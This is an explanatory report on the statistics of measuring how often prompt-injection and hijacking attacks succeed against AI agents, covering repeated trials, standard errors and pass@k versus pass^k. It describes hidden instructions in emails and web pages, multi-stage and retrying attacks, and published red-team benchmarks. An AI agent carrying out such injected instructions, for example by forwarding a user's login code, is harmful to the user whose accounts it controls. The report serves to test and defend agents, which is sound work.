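# Attack success rates for AI agents: repeated trials, measures and sample sizes

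## Why one test run says little about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, over many steps. The model only produces text. A surrounding program executes the tool calls in that text and passes the results back to the model for the next step. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. Agents read material written by strangers and can act on a user's accounts, so developers and outside evaluators test whether an attacker can take them over. The result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

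Suppose a user asks an AI agent that manages their email to summarize the morning's messages. The agent opens the messages one by one, and the text of each is added to the model's input for its next step. In one message, an attacker has hidden an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest login code to an outside address. Hiding instructions in content the agent reads is called indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one input, with no reliable separation between instructions and data. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this kind of takeover agent hijacking.

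In this report, a run is one execution of the agent on a task, from start to finish. A trajectory is the sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results from a run. A scenario is one fixed combination of user task, environment and attacker's goal. An attempt is a run in which the agent faces an attack, and a repeat is a further attempt with the same attack in the same scenario.

An agent that resists an attack in one test run may not resist it in the next. In the email scenario, the agent may write the summary and leave the login code alone the first time, then forward the code when the tester repeats the same scenario. When CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times on an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024, the average attack success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after all 25.

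### Where chance enters

The most direct source of chance is the way a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities q and draws one token at random:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes less likely choices more probable when raised and less probable when lowered. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy customer-support agent with four possible next actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of denying the request. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%, and raising it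 to 2 cuts that chance to 45%. The least likely action remains possible at all three temperatures, and in a security test it may be the one that matters. If the token that opens a "forward this message" call has a 2% chance at some step, about one run in fifty will choose it at that step.

On real servers, runs can differ even at a temperature of 0, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server also processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified this dependence on the batch as the main source of variation at temperature 0, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) also describes it. *Understanding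 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the number and type of graphics processors matter too. The differences in the scores are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the decoder takes. The email agent's behaviour can therefore depend on what other customers are asking the same server.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report a case of this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, with a coding agent at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a widely used web framework. In two runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and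 solved the task.

Operators can make runs exactly repeatable, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% when the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for serving models, is on. The earlier figure from Thinking Machines Lab was 61.5%. Repeatable runs help testers find out why an agent misbehaved, but repeating a run doesn't give them a second observation, because it reproduces the same result. A small change to the wording of the attacker's email could still produce a different one.

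The agent's environment also changes between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, files and the clock, which a fixed random seed can't control. In the email case, a new message may arrive between two runs and push the attacker's message further down the inbox. Testers can deal with much of this by replaying a saved copy of the environment. Timing is harder to control. A tool may respond late, and the harness then retries or continues without the response. In *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding agents, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a fault in which parallel tool calls collided and crashed the agent, leaving little trace in the final answer.

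Security tests add another source of variation when a second language model plays the attacker and improvises. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated each of six combinations of model and attack condition three times with identical settings. The standard deviation of the ASR averaged 7.1 percentage points and ranged from 0 to 11.5. The paper attributes this variation entirely to the attacker's side of the dialogue, but the targets are also language models and may have contributed to it. The figures would also fit runs of only six to ten tasks, where one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 to 17 points.

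Finally, another model often judges whether the attack succeeded. Podivilov and colleagues had two model judges compare the same pairs of trajectories, and the judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. The experiment does not measure how often a single judge contradicts itself, but it does show how many verdicts are close enough to change with a different judge. A judge may also respond more to the agent's account of its work than to the work itself. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), a study of web agents under prompt injection, looked at tasks that a judge had passed without an attack and failed with one. In 13.4% of them, the agent had taken the same actions both times and only its final message differed.

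### Identical settings, different outcomes

Podivilov and colleagues paired each of 16 programming scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly rude, which made 32 test points. They ran a single configuration five times on all 32, using GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on their own servers. They used automatic checks to decide whether each run had passed.

| Passes in five runs | Test points |
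|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Fifteen points always passed, one always failed, and sixteen varied. The varying points are half of the total, though the paper calls them "a small set of unstable points". Calculating from the counts, two randomly chosen runs on the same point disagree about 26% of the time. Yet the benchmark's overall quality index varied little over the five runs, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The index averages over many points and several kinds of score, so a pass gained in one place tends to offset a pass lost in another. A stable index is therefore no evidence that the agent behaves consistently in any particular scenario.

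Wiedmann and colleagues found the same instability on a larger scale. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images or to predict how RNA molecules fold. The study varied the information the agent received, the time limit, the underlying model and two other settings, and ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks. An agent finished a run if it submitted an answer within the time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished some of the five runs but not others. This share was 18% on the easiest task to finish and 72% on the hardest. Some of this variation probably comes from agents that work close to the time limit. However, scores also varied among finished runs that made a genuine attempt at the task, and differences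 between repeats of the same configuration accounted for slightly more than half of that variance.

An agent's score on a single long task can vary greatly from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Comparing only the first run of each model would give the opposite ranking from comparing only the third.

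Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures on SWE-Bench-Verified, a standard set of 500 software repair tasks. They ran each configuration ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in total. The overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the configuration. The spread at temperature 0 was no smaller than at the usual settings.

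These four studies measure task completion, not attacks. Chance affects both in the same ways, but the amount of variation may differ, since an attack that almost always or almost never works leaves little room for it. Evidence from attacked agents is more limited. *AdvSim2Real* compared 9,449 pairs of runs that shared the same agent, task and random seed, one run with an attack and one without. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent did well without the attack and badly with it. In 5.5%, the reverse happened. There is no reason to expect an injected instruction to help the agent with its task, so the paper treats the 5.5% as a measure of chance. Chance presumably also accounts for some of the 29.1%.

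Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, measured the ASR of attacks on multi-agent trading systems. An attack succeeded when it changed a day's decision to the one the attacker wanted. They ran each of 31 settings three times at temperature 0, on the same 50 combinations of trading day and asset. Two measurements of the same setting differed by 4.2 points on average, and one pair in ten differed by more than 11. Part of this variation arose because the test made a new selection of news items and posts to poison each time. They advise treating differences of only a few points as only indicative.

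### The success probability and its standard error

In a simple model of repeated trials, each attempt at one attack in one scenario succeeds with probability p. This probability covers every source of chance that the test leaves free to vary, so it depends on the agent, the scenario, the attack and the test conditions. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for more consistent results may therefore measure a different p from the one users face. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0.

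If the tester makes n attempts and no attempt influences another, the number of successes X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n attempts succeed. Let p be 30%, a rate at which few people would trust an agent with their email. A single run then has a 70% chance of showing an agent that resists. Five runs all show resistance with a probability of 0.7^5, or 17%. The full range of results from five runs looks like this:

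| Successes in five runs | Measured ASR | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 60% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.2% |

If testers each ran the same attack on the same agent five times, about one in six would report an ASR of 0%, and about as many would report 60% or more.

The standard error puts this scatter into one number. Score each attempt 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of n scores has variance np(1 − p). The measured rate is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

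SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 30%, the standard error is 46 percentage points with one run, 20 with five, 14 with ten and 4.6 with a hundred. It shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. In practice p is unknown, so testers use the measured rate instead. This works reasonably well when there are many successes and many failures. It fails when there are no successes, because the formula then gives an error of zero, even after only five runs.

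The model holds only if p stays constant and the attempts are independent. The attempts are not independent if the agent keeps a memory from one run to the next, and p changes if the provider updates the AI model halfway through the test or the attacker rewrites the email after every failure. Runs from different scenarios usually have different values of p, so pooling them takes extra care. For some purposes, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, or that all of them do, matters more than the average.

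### An email agent tested 400 times

From here on, the worked example is an invented test. A company has built an email agent like the one above and wants to know how well it withstands indirect prompt injection. Its testers write 40 scenarios, each with its own mailbox, its own user request and one message containing a hidden instruction. They run the agent 10 times in each scenario, for 400 runs in all. They keep the attacker's message unchanged and restore the mailbox to its starting state before every run. The agent carries out the hidden instruction in 6 runs, 5 in one scenario and 1 in another. It resists every time in the other 38 scenarios.

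## How chance builds up over a long run

Each of the 400 runs of the email agent contained one hostile message. In daily use, an agent may read hundreds of messages or web pages in a single run, and each additional hostile one raises the attacker's odds of success. An attack may also require the agent to take several wrong steps in a row, which lowers those odds.

### Many openings, many stages

Let h be the probability that a hostile page hijacks the agent, given that no earlier page has done so. If h is the same for every page, the agent gets past one page with probability 1 − h and past m pages with probability (1 − h)^m. The probability of at least one hijacking is

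P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − h)^m

At 0.5% per page, 100 hostile pages give a 39% chance of at least one successful attack, and 138 pages give even odds. For a few pages, the probability is close to m × h. Ten pages give 4.9%, for example, where m × h is 5%. With more pages, the probability grows more slowly than m × h because some runs would contain more than one successful page. Only hostile pages count towards m, so an agent that reads 1,000 pages, 100 of them hostile, also faces a 39% chance.

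By contrast, each extra stage an attack needs lowers its chance of success, though it can also gain the attacker more. To steal the login code, the attacker needs the agent to open the message, adopt the hidden instruction, find the code and send it. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time once the stage before it has succeeded, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.8^4, or 41%. A fifth stage would lower this to 33%. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of known incidents, traces a development from two-stage exploits in 2023 to five-stage attacks. The first five-stage attack was Morris II, a worm demonstrated in 2024 that entered through email, stored itself in the email database and copied itself to other systems.

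Retries inside the run can make up for this. If the attacker gets two independent tries at each of the four stages, each stage succeeds 96% of the time and the whole attack succeeds 85% of the time. *AgentLAB* (2026) tested attacks that spread a malicious task over several turns and adapt each message to the agent's last response. The ASR rose steadily with the number of turns allowed, and one type of attack on a Qwen model levelled off at about 90% by the third turn. The extra turns in these tests mostly gave the attacker more chances, since the rate would have fallen if each turn had been another stage the attack had to pass.

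Real attacks can combine repeated attempts with a series of stages that must all succeed. Suppose each of 100 hostile pages has a 0.5% chance of gaining a foothold, and the attacker must then complete three more stages, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance that a given page leads to a full attack is 0.5% × 0.8^3, or 0.256%. Over the whole run, the chance of at least one full attack is 23%, compared with a 39% chance of at least one foothold.

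### Reaching the hostile content

An agent that fails at its ordinary work may never encounter the attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Who Pays the Price?* using StakeBench, a benchmark of attacks on shopping agents in a simulated online store. They ran each of 264 attack cases three times on each of four combinations of agent program and language model, for 3,168 runs in all. Attacks hidden in page content succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination.

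In a smaller experiment with one of the two agent programs, Wang and colleagues hid instructions to buy a product of the attacker's choice and changed only where the agent started. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started at the store's homepage and 97.2% of runs that started at the hidden instruction. After inspecting the trajectories, they attribute the gap to runs that went wrong before the agent reached the instruction. If the agent was equally susceptible in both conditions, about 73% of the runs from the homepage reached it (70.8 divided by 97.2). They conclude that the measured rates are a lower bound for more capable agents, which would reach the instruction more often, but this follows only if those agents are no better at resisting it.

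*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) directly counted the attacks that the agent never reached. The study ran GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, once in each of 20 scenarios, with the attack in the result of one of the first five tool calls.

| Tool call with the attack | Runs that reached it | Hijackings | Share of all 20 runs | Share of runs that reached it |
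|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The tasks needed only three tool calls, so an attack in the fourth or fifth call came after the task would normally have ended. The values in the last column also fall, which could mean that the agent resists attacks better later in a run, but each value after the first row is based on seven runs or fewer.

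### When the risk changes during a run

The formula for many openings assumes that the risk per page is constant and that the outcome on one page doesn't affect the next. The test of the email agent shows how much these assumptions matter. Taken at face value, its results give a hijacking rate of 50% in one scenario, 10% in another and zero in the other 38, or 1.5% on average. Suppose a single run contains 100 hostile messages. If each message is drawn at random from the 40 scenarios, the formula applies with h at 1.5% and gives a 78% chance of at least one hijacking. If one scenario is instead picked at random for each run and all 100 messages are of that type, the chance is 5%, because 38 of the 40 types never work. The average risk per message is the same in both cases. When risk varies between runs, successes are concentrated in the vulnerable runs, so more runs have none.

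An agent may also notice an attack and become wary. In the *ClawSafety* (2026) tests, attackers placed false alerts on web dashboards. When all the dashboards showed alerts at once, the agent became suspicious of the pattern and rejected every one. Suppose each page has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent and a 2% chance of putting it on guard for the rest of the run. The chance of a hijacking over 100 pages is then 18%, compared with 39% if the agent never became wary. It can't exceed 20% in a run of any length, because the agent is four times as likely to become wary as to fall for the attack. Testers can't assume that an agent will become wary, though. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, runs in which the agent names the injection and refuses it are rare.

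A first wrong step can have the opposite effect and serve as a precedent for more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their input contains their own earlier errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering. The experiments used simple, repetitive tasks such as keeping a running sum, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. But the effect on attacks could be large. If an attack needs four wrong steps and each has an independent 30% chance, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. If the first wrong step raises the chance of each later one to 80%, it succeeds 15% of the time. However, in some *INFUSE* runs, the agent adopted the attacker's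 framing but never carried out the harmful action.

### The half-life model of task success

The best-known constant-risk model of AI agents concerns ordinary tasks. The research organisation METR had measured how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, where length means the time a human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every human-minute of a task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

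S(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

T50, the agent's half-life, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In this model, a task is a long series of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right.

If the risk of failure is constant, the task length for 80% success should be 0.32 times the length for 50%, which METR's data can test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the 50% length was 59 minutes, which implies 19 minutes at 80%. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, while a constant risk implies about three times.

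In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as they proceed. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the risk of failure, or hazard, changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6.

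The same curve can arise without any agent improving during a task. Suppose some tasks carry a high constant risk per minute and others a low one. At long durations, nearly all the successes come from the low-risk tasks, so the pooled success rate falls more slowly and the risk appears to decline. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such success curves cannot rule out a constant or even a rising risk within each task. In one simulation with a constant risk in every task, the fitted k was 0.53.

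Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If each task has its own constant risk, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If pairs of runs succeed more often than that, the risk rises within tasks. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk. When the pairs came from different batches of runs, the estimates suggested a rising risk for all five leading models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one.

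Even this reading holds only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a complete 24-step task. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a further experiment, longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. A second model showed a larger drop at longer lengths. These were not agent tasks, but they show that early steps can become harder just because the task is longer. It therefore remains unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

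Little of the half-life model carries over to attacks. Human working time is a poor measure of the risk, because an agent that works for ten hours without meeting hostile content runs no risk of indirect injection, while one bad page can hijack it in the first minute. Ordinary failures end the task, but StakeBench showed that they can also protect the agent from an attack it would otherwise have reached. An attacker can also choose where to put hostile content and how much of it to plant, so the risk need not be spread evenly over the run. The statistical lesson does carry over, which is that a pooled curve over different scenarios can't show how the risk changes within a run.

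### Does variance compound?

It is tempting to say that variance compounds over a long run. For the outcome of an attack, this is wrong. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is never more than 0.25. At 0.5% per hostile page, the variance first rises with the number of pages and then falls:

| Hostile pages | Chance of at least one hijacking | Variance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
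| 10 | 4.9% | 0.047 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.239 |
| 138 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.007 |

With 1,000 hostile pages the outcome is almost certain, so it varies little between runs, but the variety of paths keeps growing. If an agent takes its most common action 90% of the time at each step, it does so at every step of a 20-step run only 12% of the time. Different paths can lead to the same result, but they can also change what an attacker can use. *AgentDoG2* (2026) points out that runs of the same task produce different files and intermediate states, so the places where an attack can enter are not fully known before the run starts.

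Some choices along the path matter far more than others. The law of total variance gives a way to measure this. Let Y be the outcome and Z a choice the agent makes early in the run:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z])

The first term is the average variance that remains once the choice is known. The second is the variance that the choice explains. Suppose the email agent opens every message in full in a quarter of its runs, and the attack succeeds in 90% of those. In the other runs it starts from short previews, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time. The overall ASR is 30%, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The variance within each group is 0.09. The remaining 0.12, or 57% of the total, comes from how the agent chose to read the mail, a choice it made before seeing any hostile text.

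The same split applies at any later point, with Z standing for everything that has happened so far. As the run proceeds, the explained part grows on average and the remaining part shrinks, reaching zero when the outcome is known. Extra steps can therefore spread the same uncertainty over more decisions without adding variance.

### Noise, ambiguity and changing plans

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) examined three possible causes of such differences between runs: random noise during execution, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from run to run. They used tasks from the OSWorld benchmark to test agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

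To remove sampling noise, the researchers set the temperature to 0 on three smaller models and used a serving method that prevents the batch effects described earlier. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. None of the models became fully consistent. OpenCUA, for example, solved 25.9% of tasks in an average run, but only 18.0% in all three. Also giving each model a fixed plan did not consistently improve the results further.

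The other explanations were tested on three stronger models, again with three runs per task. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
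| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, but the researchers used the grading scripts to write them, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the grader would check. Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. These plans also contained lessons from past successes and failures, so the gains don't come from consistency alone. The experiments show that all three causes can matter, but not how much of the variance each one explains.

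Ambiguity may matter for security too, because an attacker can try to make the choices that a request leaves open. StakeBench supports this indirectly, since it varied the attacker's product and not the clarity of the user's request. Its instructions to buy the attacker's product succeeded in 71% and 79% of runs on the two agent programs when the product was in the category the user wanted, and in 31% and 28% when it was in another category.

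### Restarting from a saved point

A tester can find the step that decided a run by resuming the run many times from each of several points. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success from that point. If the estimate changes sharply between two neighbouring points, the outcome was largely decided between them.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how the chance of success changed during failed runs of a coding agent. They repeated the recorded commands in a fresh environment, checked after each step that the result matched the original, and saved the state at regular intervals. They then ran the agent eight times from each saved state. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 points between two saved states, they tested the steps in between, then increased the number of runs to 32 for each of the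 two states on either side of the largest drop. In one case, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 runs started just before a file search led it to the wrong part of the program, and in none of the 32 started just after.

The method takes a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations per failed run. It also works only on tasks with mixed results, because an agent that always fails has no chance of success to lose. Of 150 tasks, only 21 qualified, and the team obtained complete results for 47 failed runs. The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. A single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in 17 runs, while in the other 30 the chance of success declined gradually over several steps.

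Even with this many continuations, the exact step is hard to identify. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the right step in only 28% of cases and came within three steps in 47%. Reading the transcript does not reliably identify the step either. Four language models were used as judges to mark the first mistake, but the agent's chance of success did not drop at all at 64 of the 95 marked steps that the team tested.

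The saved state must include everything that affects the rest of the run. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, saves the files and the matching conversation history after every turn. It bans background processes, so nothing else needs saving. Desktop agents may have programs open, and *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes copying the memory and disk of a virtual machine for each continuation. Separate copies prevent one continuation from affecting another.

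In a security test, the same method can be used to track the attacker's chance of success during a run. Testers of the email agent could save its state just before and just after it opens the hostile message, then compare how often the attack succeeds in continuations from each state. The StakeBench experiment with different starting points was a coarse version of this.

Continuations from one saved state share the same history, so they can't replace complete runs for estimating the overall ASR. In the example with full messages and previews, 100 complete runs estimate the 30% rate with a standard error of 4.6 points. If the tester instead saves a single run after the agent has chosen how to read the mail and continues it 100 times, the result will be close to either 90% or 10%, with a standard error of 35 points as an estimate of the overall rate.

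## Choosing the measure: average, any success or every success

The test of the email agent produced 6 hijackings in 400 runs, an average success rate of 1.5%. The attacks succeeded at least once in 2 of the 40 scenarios, or 5%, but never in all ten runs of a scenario. The odds of success are very different for an attacker with a single try, one who can keep sending emails and one who needs every attempt to succeed. The choice of measure should therefore depend on which attacker the testers are worried about.

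### Three rates for three situations

Let p_i be the probability that a single attempt succeeds in scenario i, and let N be the number of scenarios. The average ASR is the mean of these probabilities:

average ASR = (1/N) Σ p_i

The any-success rate at k is the probability that at least one of k attempts in the same scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so

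any-success rate at k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

The all-success rate at k is the probability that every one of the k attempts succeeds, again averaged over the scenarios:

all-success rate at k = (1/N) Σ p_i^k

For k = 1 the three rates are identical, but as k grows, the any-success rate rises and the all-success rate falls.

The average ASR is the right measure for expected harm per encounter. If the company's agents process 10,000 hostile emails a month and these resemble the ones in the test, an average of 1.5% means about 150 hijackings. This total is the same whether the hijackings come from two scenarios or from all 40. The mix of scenarios still matters, because an attack that makes up one fortieth of the test may be much rarer or more common in real use.

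Hijackings also differ in the damage they do. The five malicious tasks in CAISI's experiment ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than the average of 57%, but it would do far more damage than the harmless email. Testers can allow for this by multiplying each p_i by the cost of a success before averaging. Suppose a hijacking costs $10 in the email agent's more vulnerable scenario and $10,000 in the scenario with a single hijacking. The expected cost per attempt is (0.5 × $10 + 0.1 × $10,000) / 40, or about $25, and more than 99% of it comes from the $10,000 scenario.

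The any-success rate is suitable when an attacker can retry. Another email takes almost no effort to send, and one stolen login code may be all the attacker needs. The number of attempts, k, should reflect how many the attacker can make before someone notices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that real-world attackers rarely get many attempts at one target, since each further attempt raises the chance of detection.

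The all-success rate applies when an attack has to work reliably. A fraudster may need three copies of the same agent to approve a payment, or may plan five thefts and expect the first failure to raise the alarm. Engineers also need a reliable attack if they want to replay it to check a fix. Most attackers need only one success, however, so a low all-success rate doesn't show that an agent is safe.

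The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks in which a simulated employee supplies information and changes instructions along the way. It measured task success, but the arithmetic is the same for attacks.

| Model | Average success | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
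| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |

Ranking the models by any success reverses their order by every success. Grok solved almost every task at least once but none consistently, while Sol tended to solve a task either every time or never. The differences in average success are too small to show which model is better on that measure.

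### Where pass@k and pass^k come from

Researchers often call the any-success rate pass@k and the all-success rate pass^k. Both names come from tests of how well models do tasks, and they cause confusion in security tests.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early programming model, on 164 small Python problems. It adopted pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k programs passes the automatic tests. That makes sense for programming, because the tests can identify a working program and the user can discard the rest. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

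*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same task, because a customer who wants to change a flight can't discard seven failed conversations and keep the eighth. An agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

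In a security test, either side's success can count as a pass. With p as the attacker's chance in one attempt, the names correspond as follows:

| Event in k attempts | Probability | If a hijacking counts as success | If resistance counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hijacking | 1 − (1 − p)^k | pass@k | 1 − pass^k |
| A hijacking every time | p^k | pass^k | 1 − pass@k |
| No hijacking | (1 − p)^k | 1 − pass@k | pass^k |

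The probability that the agent resists all k attempts, its pass^k, is one minus the attacker's any-success rate. The attacker's pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For p = 30% and k = 5, the agent's pass^5 is 17% and the attacker's is 0.2%. A reader who mistakes the 0.2% for a measure of risk would think the agent almost invulnerable, when the attacker has an 83% chance of at least one success.

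*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) is a security benchmark that reports pass^k. It tested agents on 35 tasks, such as answering support tickets or managing a mailbox, and ran each task five times. A run counts as a success if the agent satisfies all the security conditions for the task, so pass^k measures the agent's resistance to attack. When a simulated user took part in the conversation, pass^k fell from 72.2% at k = 1 to 59.6% at k = 5, so the attacker's any-success rate rose from 27.8% to 40.4%.

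Aleksandrov and colleagues calculate the ASR as one minus pass^1, but some of the tasks contain no attack. In one, a verified customer asks for a refund. The conditions can require an action as well as forbid one, so an agent that wrongly refused the refund could add to the "attack success rate". The single-run figure of 27.8% is also well below the paper's main result of 41.1%. It matches an additional experiment on nine of the 14 models, which left out the three GPT-5 models. Those three had the highest rates in the main test, from 65% to 79%.

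The results also show that the weakest area can depend on k. In a single run, attacks succeeded more often on email tasks (48.5%) than on tasks that involved managing computing resources (41.6%). Over five runs, however, they succeeded at least once on more of the computing tasks (60.1%) than the email tasks (57.1%). A company that used the average ASR to decide which defences to improve first would start with email, although an attacker with five tries would succeed slightly more often on the computing tasks.

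### Estimating the rates from repeated runs

Suppose the attack succeeded in c of n runs of one scenario, and the testers want the any-success rate at some k no larger than n. They could look at the first k runs and record whether any of them succeeded. But this would ignore the remaining runs, and a different order could give a different answer. It is better to average over every possible set of k runs. There are C(n, k) such sets, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

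any-success rate at k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The same counting gives the all-success rate, because C(c, k) of the sets contain only successes:

all-success rate at k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, k) is zero when a is smaller than k. Chen and colleagues introduced the first formula, and Yao and colleagues introduced the second. To score a whole test, the tester applies the chosen formula to each scenario and averages the results.

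Both estimators are unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the test they would average out at the true rate. To see why, take any particular set of k runs. If the runs are independent, the set contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula averages over all such sets, and an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased even if the sets overlap. Chen and colleagues prove it by summing over every possible value of c. They use the identity

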